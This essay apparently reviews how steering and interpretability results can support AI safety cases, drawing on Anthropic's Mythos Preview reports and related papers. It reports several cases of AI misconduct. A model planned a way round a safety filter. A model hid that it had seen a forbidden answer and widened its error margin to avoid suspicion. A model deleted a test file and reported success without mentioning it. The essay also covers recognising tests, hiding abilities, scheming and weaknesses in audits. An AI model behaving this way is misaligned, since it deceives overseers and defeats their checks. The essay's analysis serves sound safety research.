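| Feature added, moderate | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Feature added, strong | 100% | 90% | 10% |

An auditor who tested only the strong addition might conclude that the feature is a safeguard and recommend turning it up, although a moderate increase would make the action more common. One who tested only the subtraction would conclude that the feature promotes the action. Auditors should test several strengths in both directions and count refusals separately from runs in which the model does the task by ordinary means.

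The evidence that the feature has a negative connotation is suggestive. The ten emotion vectors most similar to it all represent negative, agitated states, and the closest are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine with these is only 0.13, so less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them. Strong steering may also push the feature above any value it reaches in ordinary runs, and the refusals could then come from a hidden pathway. The firm result concerns one session, where the feature could reduce the search in two different ways.

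The same investigation shows why a feature's label is a poor guide to what the model is doing. In one session, a safety filter blocked the model, which then planned a way round it. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser (its new name for an activation oracle trained without labelled examples), whose descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but not a belief that this was wrong.

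In a rarer and more worrying case, an early version accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for manipulation were active during the concealment. This result is more encouraging than that of DeLeeuw and colleagues, who found that features labelled "deception" mostly stayed inactive during lies in a board game. But the researchers who examined the early version already knew what it had done, and they did not intervene on the features, so the case does not show how often such features would reveal concealment or whether they contribute to it.

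### Effects that change during training

All of these experiments used early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes that destructive behaviour is much rarer and less severe in the final version. Anyone who cites the steering results as evidence about the released model is assuming that the directions have the same effects in that model.

Other results in the system card make this assumption doubtful. When the researchers tried to explain how post-training had changed the model's behaviour, they found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activity. So if a feature that once promoted cheating has become less active, an auditor can't conclude from this that the model now cheats less.

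The researchers also compared behaviour directly. They cut off transcripts just before the model had misbehaved and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model was more likely to cheat at tasks or be overeager, but slightly less likely to deceive or act destructively. The researchers traced some unwanted actions to their origin by searching the training data for key phrases and finding examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. This simple search was more informative than the feature comparison. Auditors who want to make a claim about a released model should ask for access to its training data and repeat the main interventions on the released version.

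### How often Mythos Preview recognises a test

Suppressing evaluation awareness makes most sense if the model has that awareness. Anthropic measured it in automated audits, where an AI investigator places the model in invented scenarios. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the activation verbaliser just before each of the model's replies and checked whether the verbaliser's description referred to a test.

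They found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness in 7.6 per cent. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not mention the test. About 29 per cent of conversations contained at least some unspoken awareness, a higher share than for turns because a long conversation has more opportunities for awareness to appear. A report that gives only the figure for turns could therefore lead readers to underestimate how common awareness is.

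As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 real coding sessions inside the company. It indicated awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, so the verbaliser did not indicate awareness indiscriminately. However, the audit scenarios involved higher stakes than most coding sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in high-stakes deployment. The researchers also built a probe from the difference between prompts with and without a mention of testing. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions, so the 7.6 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate.

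AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that all the models it tested, including Mythos Preview, could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from deployment data when asked to. This need not conflict with the verbaliser result, which was meant to measure how often Mythos Preview recognises a test without prompting. A model may be able to make a distinction that it seldom makes unasked. Both results matter for a safety case. A model with a deceptive objective would have a reason to use the ability, even if today's models rarely do.

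### What suppression changed in Mythos Preview

For the suppression experiment, Anthropic built three directions from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that does not, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that behaves consistently. The control directions came from pairs with similar sentence structure but unrelated content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are better controls than random features because they differ from the real directions mainly in what the prompts mean.

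The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, with a strength of about a tenth of the average size of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest steering the model could take without producing strange output. Subtracting any of the three directions made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most, but unprompted deception and cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator also increased. The control directions had small or statistically insignificant effects.

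The rise in deception came from slight changes in the scores that another model assigned, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic concludes that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

The increase in cooperation with misuse is good evidence for a capacity claim about this early version, since the controls did not produce as large an increase. The small effect on deception supports only the narrow claim that subtracting these directions at this strength did not reveal serious deception in these scenarios. The model may have had no hidden tendency to deceive, or it may still have recognised the tests.

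Fewer remarks about testing would not rule out the second possibility. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, one of the meaningless control directions reduced such remarks about as much as the real ones did. The remarks can evidently decline for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness, so an auditor needs another way to check that suppression works. One option is to use a model organism that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained such models and found that steering could make them behave during tests as they would in deployment, so the method can work, at least on behaviour that researchers have planted.

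Anthropic has since applied the approach to grader awareness, in which a model represents how someone will score its work. The evidence from Mythos Preview was purely observational, as Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected what the model did. In one training task, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify any, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading, but the activation verbaliser's output described concern about how a grader would react. Anthropic found no corresponding feature in the sparse autoencoder. It is inclined to trust the verbaliser, because the descriptions recurred across many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the feature.

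Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports that steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Grader awareness also increased during training and was lower in deployment. The steering result supports a capacity claim about communication, but it does not show that grader awareness makes the model cheat, because a model can change how it describes its work without changing the work itself.

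### From the experiments to a verdict

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card for Mythos Preview, examines whether the model might cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. It distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model acts as a single agent with consistent misaligned goals, even if it hides them most of the time. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only on certain inputs and is otherwise safe. A deceptive objective is closer to coherent misalignment.

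The report concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The argument goes as follows.

1. Neither the audit nor trial use revealed a coherent misaligned goal.
2. The model therefore has no such goal, or it hid the goal, or nothing in the assessment brought the goal out.
3. The model probably could not have hidden a goal, because it is bad at keeping secrets and acting covertly.
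4. Trial use probably included the kinds of situation in which a dangerous tendency would matter, so the assessment would have had a good chance of bringing it out.

The third step rests on behavioural tests. Mythos Preview could not reliably keep a password secret in a long conversation. In another test, researchers told it to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time, since a model that misbehaved very rarely might escape detection in an audit. It never took the action in 4,000 attempts. When the prompt suggested a way to generate random choices, it took the action 18 times in 4,000, or 0.45 per cent. A misaligned model could fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic can't rule this out, but thinks the model probably couldn't do so convincingly without some sign in its written reasoning.

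The model might have behaved well in the audit only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic addresses this worry mainly with evidence from real use inside the company, and uses steering to cover more extreme or adversarial scenarios. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect misalignment that appears only when the model believes a situation is real, and this admission makes the report more credible. It also did not apply steering in the most realistic audit scenarios, which gave the model working tools. Steering therefore supports the audit's conclusion only weakly.

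The summary is less careful, stating that steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior" although the system card reports a clear rise in cooperation with misuse and a modest rise in deception. The summary omits the rise in cooperation with misuse because the report excludes deliberate misuse by people from the risks it considers. But deception is directly relevant to whether a model is hiding something. The summary could accurately have said that steering caused no large increase in deception.

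### Whether the audit would have found misalignment

Anthropic's own tests provide the strongest evidence against relying on the audit. The company describes four exercises in which it tried parts of its audit process on deliberately misaligned models. In the latest, the model introduced bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file, and the audit did not find this behavior.

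Anthropic reports that audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises. This is limited evidence because only one of the major exercises used a misaligned trait that the researchers had worked hard to make difficult to find. The evidence also includes an automated audit that identified 7 of 10 planted quirks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos* that the missed organism confirms a general weakness in the evaluation method. A misaligned model could pass every evaluation if it had settled on one of several fairly simple strategies during training and nobody noticed at the time. Mowshowitz is nevertheless confident that Mythos Preview is about as aligned as Anthropic believes.

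Anthropic has an answer to the audit's failure to detect the model organism. It had already said that the audit might miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the audit scenarios or in trial use. Anthropic's current use of its models would not trigger the organism's bad behaviour, so the same flaw in a released model would cause no harm unless that use changed. Monitoring during use did detect the behaviour, and the tools that screen training data flagged the data that had produced it.

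This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the model is safe to use under present conditions, but a less convincing defence of the claim that it has no dangerous tendency, because it relies on monitoring to catch what the audit missed. It also creates a problem for the third step of the argument. The researchers had not trained the organism to conceal its behaviour. The audit missed the behaviour because it never reproduced the conditions for it, so the organism's ability to conceal it was irrelevant.

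The organism's misalignment was context-dependent, so the audit's failure to detect it does not refute the claim that the audit would detect a coherent misaligned goal. But a coherently misaligned model could also wait for a rare and easily recognised situation, such as the presence of a particular tool, and would then look much like the organism from the outside. The disagreement is about whether such waiting requires the skills that Mythos Preview lacks. Waiting for an obvious signal does not require a model to act with a 1 per cent probability. It may require secrecy if the model reasons about its plan in writing or if an investigator questions it, and in that case the tests of secret-keeping support Anthropic's position.

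In AISI's own tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and both refused to help with such research much less often than earlier models. But AISI does not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests, and it does not consider the results enough to conclude that a model will never undermine safety work in real use.

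## Putting the evidence into a safety case

A steering experiment measures how often a model did something under stated conditions. It takes several steps of argument to get from that result to the claim a safety case needs, which is that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose auditors find a direction that separates prompts in which a model recognises a test from prompts in which it doesn't. They subtract this direction while the model works through 300 honeypots, and it misbehaves in none of them. It also behaved well without steering. To argue from this result that the model lacks a deceptive objective, the developer writes down four claims, each meant to support the next.

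1. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaves in at most 1 per cent of honeypots like these.
2. The model's good behaviour in these honeypots does not depend on recognising them as tests.
3. The model has no deceptive objective that it would act on in this deployment.
4. The model is safe enough to write code inside the company.

The first claim follows statistically from the records, because 300 independent runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1.0 per cent on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. Each later step needs an extra premise, which assurance engineers call a side-warrant. The second claim follows only if subtracting the direction stopped the model from recognising the tests. The third follows only if some of the honeypots would have led a model with a deceptive objective to act on it. The fourth needs separate arguments about misuse and honest mistakes.

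Developers sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. The paper uses Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments in which an item of evidence is only a reference to data. Under this rule, a developer could cite the records of the 300 runs as evidence, but would have to state "the model was not deceptive" as a claim and argue for it.

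A defeater is a reason to doubt either a claim or a step between claims. A transcript in which the model lies to a user for its own ends would count directly against the third claim. Evidence that steering only stopped the model from mentioning tests would remove the support for the second claim, though that claim might still be true. The developer can repair a faulty step with a better experiment, but has to change the claim if there is a genuine counterexample to it.

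A safety case should pair the steering result with evidence that does not depend on the same side-warrant, such as exact replays of sessions from real use or a search of the training data for examples that rewarded deception. Another 300 honeypots with a slightly different steering direction would still depend on that side-warrant.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) contains the most detailed public plan for an argument of this kind. In it, Anthropic imagines how a developer might justify deploying a much more capable model. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that the company had not yet defined but expected to cover models that could replicate autonomously, do AI research autonomously, or become a primary source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks. The imaginary developer can't rule out that its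 model is able to cause a catastrophe or cheat on safety tests. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic assumes that the experiments turn out well.

The developer first learns a dictionary of features for every layer, using sparse autoencoders or a similar method. It then looks for features related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. The argument rests on two main claims about these features. The first is that the model cannot sabotage the company's work or its oversight without activating some of them, which would trigger an investigation. The second is that the model would be caught if it changed its apparent abilities or motives depending on whether it was being tested.

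An intervention supports the second claim.

1. The developer prepares two versions of each test. One opens by stating that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and the other by stating that it is a test before deployment.
2. The developer steers "truth features", which are closely related to whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model acts as if it believed the opening statement.
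3. The developer compares the model's behaviour in the two versions.

The safety case would need three results. The model must not score significantly higher on ability tests when it acts as if nobody is monitoring it, because that would suggest it hides its abilities in tests. It must never take an opportunity to misbehave in the "unmonitored" honeypots. And the features of concern must be about equally active in both versions.

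This design has an advantage over subtracting a direction for test recognition, as Anthropic later did with its Claude models. The developer in the sketch steers in both versions, so a general disturbance from steering should affect both, and a difference between them is easier to attribute to the opening statement. But the method needs a feature that corresponds closely enough to belief, and the steering has to outweigh everything else in the prompt that makes it look like a test. The developer therefore has to check separately, in settings similar to the honeypots, when the truth features activate and whether changing them alters behaviour as a change of belief would.

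### Validating the features

A second intervention supports the claim about sabotage. The developer takes three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. In all three, some features of concern must activate every time the model misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations. Deactivating these features must also prevent the misbehaviour. Anthropic writes that this would give reassurance that the features help cause scheming and aren't merely correlated with it.

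The removal test is weaker than this suggests, because removing a direction can change a model's answers even if the model does not ordinarily use that direction. The developer would need to run the checks for hidden pathways before claiming that the organisms misbehave through these features. Strictly, though, the claim about sabotage requires instead that no harmful plan ever goes ahead while the features are inactive. A feature that always accompanies scheming would meet this requirement, even if it caused nothing. Evidence of a causal role is useful mainly as a reason to expect the two to keep occurring together on new inputs.

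Three organisms are also a very small sample. Even if the features worked on all three, and the three were drawn at random from possible schemers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 29 to 100 per cent.

The dictionary might also lack the feature that matters. To address this, the developer in the sketch estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) and how often a concept must occur before the dictionary learns a feature for it. Suppose 1,000 examples can plant a backdoor and a feature needs 50 occurrences. A random 5 per cent of the training data would contain 50 of the examples on average, but fewer nearly half the time, whereas a random 10 per cent would almost always contain enough. Anthropic expects misalignment that arises naturally to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor,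 so a dictionary that learns a feature for the backdoor should also learn one for natural misalignment.

This argument applies only to misalignment that comes from examples in the pretraining data. A goal that a model acquires during reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own actions, may have no such examples. Anthropic also doubts whether the two numbers would be practical.

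Finally, the developer tests the whole procedure in a game. A red team makes misaligned models, and a blue team must use the procedure to catch them. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features. It may train the models however it likes, as long as it can explain how such a model might arise in practice. In the sketch, the blue team catches all the misaligned models.

### The assumptions that Anthropic names

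Anthropic says that none of its three sketches fully succeeds, and it lists the weak points of this one. There may be no set of features that activates for harmful plans and rarely otherwise, since a feature for intending harm would probably also activate when the model writes about Voldemort. Whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuit it takes part in. The features might change their meaning over a long conversation, and the model could eventually reason in a way the dictionary doesn't capture. Steering may produce activations so unusual that the model detects something odd or behaves abnormally, which would undermine the test for hidden motives.

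Nobody has specified what counts as winning the game. If the red team wins once and the blue team then improves its methods and wins every later round, the blue team may have become good only at finding this red team's models. This now matters in practice because Anthropic's real audit process has already missed one model organism.

The developer must never use the features in training, because a model rewarded for keeping them inactive might learn to deceive without activating them. Anthropic notes that training on the features might prove useful, and a developer would then be tempted to weaken this rule. An auditor should therefore ask for a record of what the developer trained on, as well as the results of the interventions.

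### Checks on the experiment

The sketch specifies what the experiments should find, but an outside reviewer also has to judge whether each experiment was sound. Researchers have no agreed way to do this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

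Lan and colleagues propose that researchers collect replications, criticisms and negative results on a public platform and turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. The table shows how their early examples apply to the 300 honeypots.

| Problem | Proposed check | Application to the steering result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable examples | Use random or complete sets of data and report negative cases | Draw the honeypots at random and report runs where the model still mentioned a test |
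| No sanity checks | Run the method on baselines where it should fail | Search for the direction in a network with random weights |
| An explanation that fails on broader data | Use altered inputs and held-out kinds of input | Reword tests to look like real sessions, and the reverse |
| Steering that weakens on new kinds of input | Use diverse benchmarks | Include long coding sessions as well as short tasks |

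These are minimum requirements. Lan and colleagues recommend ablation, patching, or tests of necessity and sufficiency for a study that relies only on correlations. But an intervention that works through a planted hidden pathway could pass such tests. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating guidelines as a definitive checklist of correctness, since a study that passes a checklist may look rigorous without being so.

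Their proposal to track sources would be more useful to a safety case. Reviewers would record the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on. If someone later showed that the direction for recognising tests also responded to formal language, the developer could find and reconsider every claim that relied on it. In an ordinary report, the steering result might appear in one sentence of the summary, and readers could not tell which conclusions depended on it.

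### Whether the person deciding understands the result

A sound experiment can still mislead the person who has to approve the deployment. OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). This veto is useful only if the managers understand what they are approving.

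*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers be required to show that they understand the safety case. Each would write a statement claiming that they understand it well enough for the decision at hand, and support that claim with evidence. They should be able to explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence were weaker, and find defeaters. They may defer to an expert on part of the case, but must say so and explain why the expert deserves trust.

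Two parts of the method suit intervention results particularly well. One is the search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to be useful. A good candidate is describing a direction as "the model's belief that someone is testing it", when the direction is a list of numbers that the auditors calculated from pairs of prompts. This simplification is harmless in an argument about how steering changes behaviour in similar prompts, but it is not true enough to support the conclusion that a model steered this way doesn't know about the test. Barrett and colleagues would have the developer identify the simplification and justify using it for the decision at hand.

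The other is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether their decision depends on it. Suppose a manager doesn't know how later layers respond when auditors subtract the direction. This gap may not matter if the claim is only that steering produced no misbehaviour in these tests. If the claim is that the steered model behaved as it would in ordinary use, the gap is a defeater, and the manager has to resolve it, defer to someone with good reason, or decline to decide.

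Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that was considering an AI coding agent. They devised tests of understanding but don't yet know whether the tests work on real decision-makers. One of the tests would be easy to adapt to interventions. The manager would receive a plausible but flawed argument, such as "the deception direction was inactive, so the model was honest", and have to find the flaw. A manager who accepts the argument isn't ready to approve a case that relies on interventions.

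### Evidence from the whole life of a model

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering, object to the assumption behind most AI safety cases that a finished model is safe to deploy if tests reveal no serious problem. Aircraft engineers instead argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of that argument.

Their example case starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events threaten this goal: deceptive alignment and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer presents evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Some risk will remain, so the developer has to document it, and someone responsible for the system has to accept it or pay for further reductions. As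 an example, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer might then accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

On this approach, the 300 steered honeypots would not be enough on their own to make the case against deceptive alignment. The developer would also have to explain what it did in training to make a deceptive objective less likely, and when it would repeat the experiment. Repeating it matters because the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training. A steering result from an early version belongs in the development part of the case, and the developer needs another one for the version it releases.

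Feakins and colleagues mention interpretability only briefly, saying that a qualitative understanding of a model's internals might inform a safety case. They don't specify how much evidence would be enough. Gathering evidence throughout a system's life doesn't solve the problem of detection either, because a developer could repeat the same insensitive test at every stage and fail to detect the same objective each time.

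### Building the opposite case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also reviewed a real safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. It reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do so, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. DeepMind supported the second premise with behavioural tests.

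Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. To weigh each piece of evidence E for a claim C, they asked whether E would be more likely if C were true than if it were false. As a formula, this is the likelihood ratio

P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

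A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. The reviewers did not publish numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They instead judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The reviewers' questions also apply to the steered honeypots. Is good behaviour under steering a reasonable stand-in for good behaviour when the model really doesn't suspect a test, are the results robust, and do they carry over to deployment?

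The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's assumption that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had concluded from this assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024, which affected 8.5 million computers, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost more than 460 million dollars. Neither involved stealth. The CrowdStrike update is a serious problem for the assumption, but the Knight Capital error is less convincing because the reviewers define severe financial harm as losses above a billion dollars. Both were also accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose.

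Besides listing objections, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In the most relevant one, they conclude that DeepMind's tests can't justify its claim. They point out that DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't hiding its abilities, that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the same tools and memory as the deployed one. Finally, the tests observed behaviour, while the claim was that the model lacked an internal ability.

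A reviewer could write a similar counter-case against the steering result, so interventions may not fill that last gap. The reviewer's main claim would be that the steered model still recognised the honeypots and behaved well for that reason. In support, the reviewer could point out that the auditors knew only that the model mentioned tests less often, and that a meaningless control direction had the same effect in Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer could add that a model may represent a test in several ways, and the auditors subtracted only one direction.

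This counter-case is harder to dismiss than a note that steering might not have worked, because the developer has to explain why the rival account is less likely. A good reply would be to test the steering on model organisms that misbehave only when they don't recognise a test. The developer could also train a new classifier on activations from later layers of the steered runs. If the classifier still separated tests from real sessions, the information would still be there, and the counter-case would be stronger.

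### Internals in OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 29 September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

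As The Indian Express describes them, the guidelines include no role for interventions on a model's internals. The closest recommendation is that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that they set thresholds that would block further work. A steering experiment could help by testing whether recognition changes a model's behaviour, since the recognition rate matters most if it does.

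OpenAI does use internals elsewhere. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that classifiers on the model's activations form the first layer of its monitoring. This evidence is observational, since the classifiers only read the activations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

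### Amodei's hope and Nanda's objection

How much a safety case should rely on evidence from a model's internals depends partly on how good interpretability methods can become. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, treat the problems and scan it again. He expected such tests to become important in developers' decisions about whether to release their most capable models, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

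Interpretability evidence is most useful when a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, since this is where behavioural testing is weakest. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, but the model still has to compute its answers somehow. An auditor who can read that computation has evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in the tests. The auditor also doesn't have to explain the whole network to find a problem. If the developer never trains on the results, the interpretability check remains independent.

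Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He does not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Existing tools make errors and leave part of a network's activity unexplained. A researcher may find many deception-related features without knowing whether the unexplained part contains another. The tools are therefore much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent.

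Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence, because it can make the overall defence more reliable and help researchers understand puzzling behaviour. He is no more confident in behavioural tests than in interpretability, so a developer can't answer his objection by switching to them.

The two disagree less than their titles suggest. A method could detect most problems and still be unreliable against a deceptive objective, if the problems it misses include the most carefully hidden ones. They differ on whether internals could eventually provide the main evidence that a model is safe. For such claims, the evidence so far favours Nanda. In AuditBench, the best tool used only the target's text, and Anthropic's audits have missed a planted behaviour. This doesn't show that Amodei's goal is impossible, because that goal concerns methods that researchers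 have yet to develop.

Doctors learned how far to trust brain scans by comparing them with what surgeons and pathologists found. Auditors still have no confirmed deceptive objectives from ordinary training to compare their findings with, and better tools alone won't solve that problem.

In its verdict on Mythos Preview, Anthropic in practice treated steering much as Nanda recommends, as limited support alongside evidence from real use. A developer who adopts this approach should check that the safety case would still hold if the steering result turned out to be worthless. If it wouldn't, the case relies on that result more than anyone has shown is justified.

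### One steering result in three wordings

The developer with the 300 honeypots must now write a sentence for the safety case. Suppose the auditors drew the honeypots independently from a large and varied collection, steered the version that the developer will release, and confirmed that the steered model could still complete ordinary tasks. Suppose they also trained ten copies of the model to misbehave only when they did not recognise a test. The same steering exposed the misbehaviour in eight of these copies and produced none in ten copies without that training.

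| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Too strong | "Steering showed that the model behaves well even when it does not know it is being tested. It therefore has no deceptive objective." |
| Defensible | "We subtracted direction v at strength s in 300 randomly drawn honeypots, and the released model misbehaved in none (at most 1.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence). The same procedure exposed 8 of 10 copies trained to misbehave only when they did not recognise a test. This is moderate evidence that the model's good behaviour in such honeypots does not depend on recognising them. It does not cover objectives that these honeypots would fail to bring out." |
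| Too weak | "We steered the model's internal representations and observed no misalignment." |

The third wording is true, but it would also be true if the steering had been too weak to do anything. A model with a deceptive objective could easily have produced the same result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and this wording should not affect the decision.

The ten trained copies make the second wording informative because they provide an estimate of the detection rate. If steering would expose real test-dependent misbehaviour 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely from a model without the tendency as from a model with it. That would lower a 5 per cent prior probability to about 1 per cent. But with only ten copies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. At 44 per cent,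 the ratio is 1.8 and the probability falls only to 2.8 per cent. If a real case were much harder to expose than the trained copies, with a detection rate of 10 per cent, the ratio would be 1.1 and the probability would fall only to 4.5 per cent. The word "moderate" therefore depends on a judgement that a real case would not be too different from the trained copies, and a reviewer could reasonably say "weak" instead.

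To move from the third wording to the second, the developer has to answer five defeaters.

| Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|
| The steering was too weak, or only stopped remarks about tests. | It exposed eight of the ten trained copies. |
| The steering damaged the model so much that it could not misbehave competently. | The steered model still completed ordinary tasks. |
| The honeypots were near copies of each other. | The auditors drew them independently from a varied collection. |
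| The result applies to an earlier version. | The auditors steered the version for release. |
| The training that created the copies made them misbehave under any steering. | Control directions of the same size, built from unrelated prompts, should not expose them. |

The developer has not yet answered the last of these, because the results from the ten untouched copies show only that steering does not create misbehaviour where there was none. Until the auditors run the control directions on the trained copies, the second wording should include "provisional" as well as "moderate".

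Two further defeaters apply to the first wording but not the second. A real deceptive objective may respond to steering differently from a planted one, and it may affect behavior only in situations that none of the honeypots contains. More steering on the same honeypots would not resolve either doubt. The developer should list both as residual doubts, state which other evidence bears on them, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. The safety case fails if only the first wording would justify deployment.
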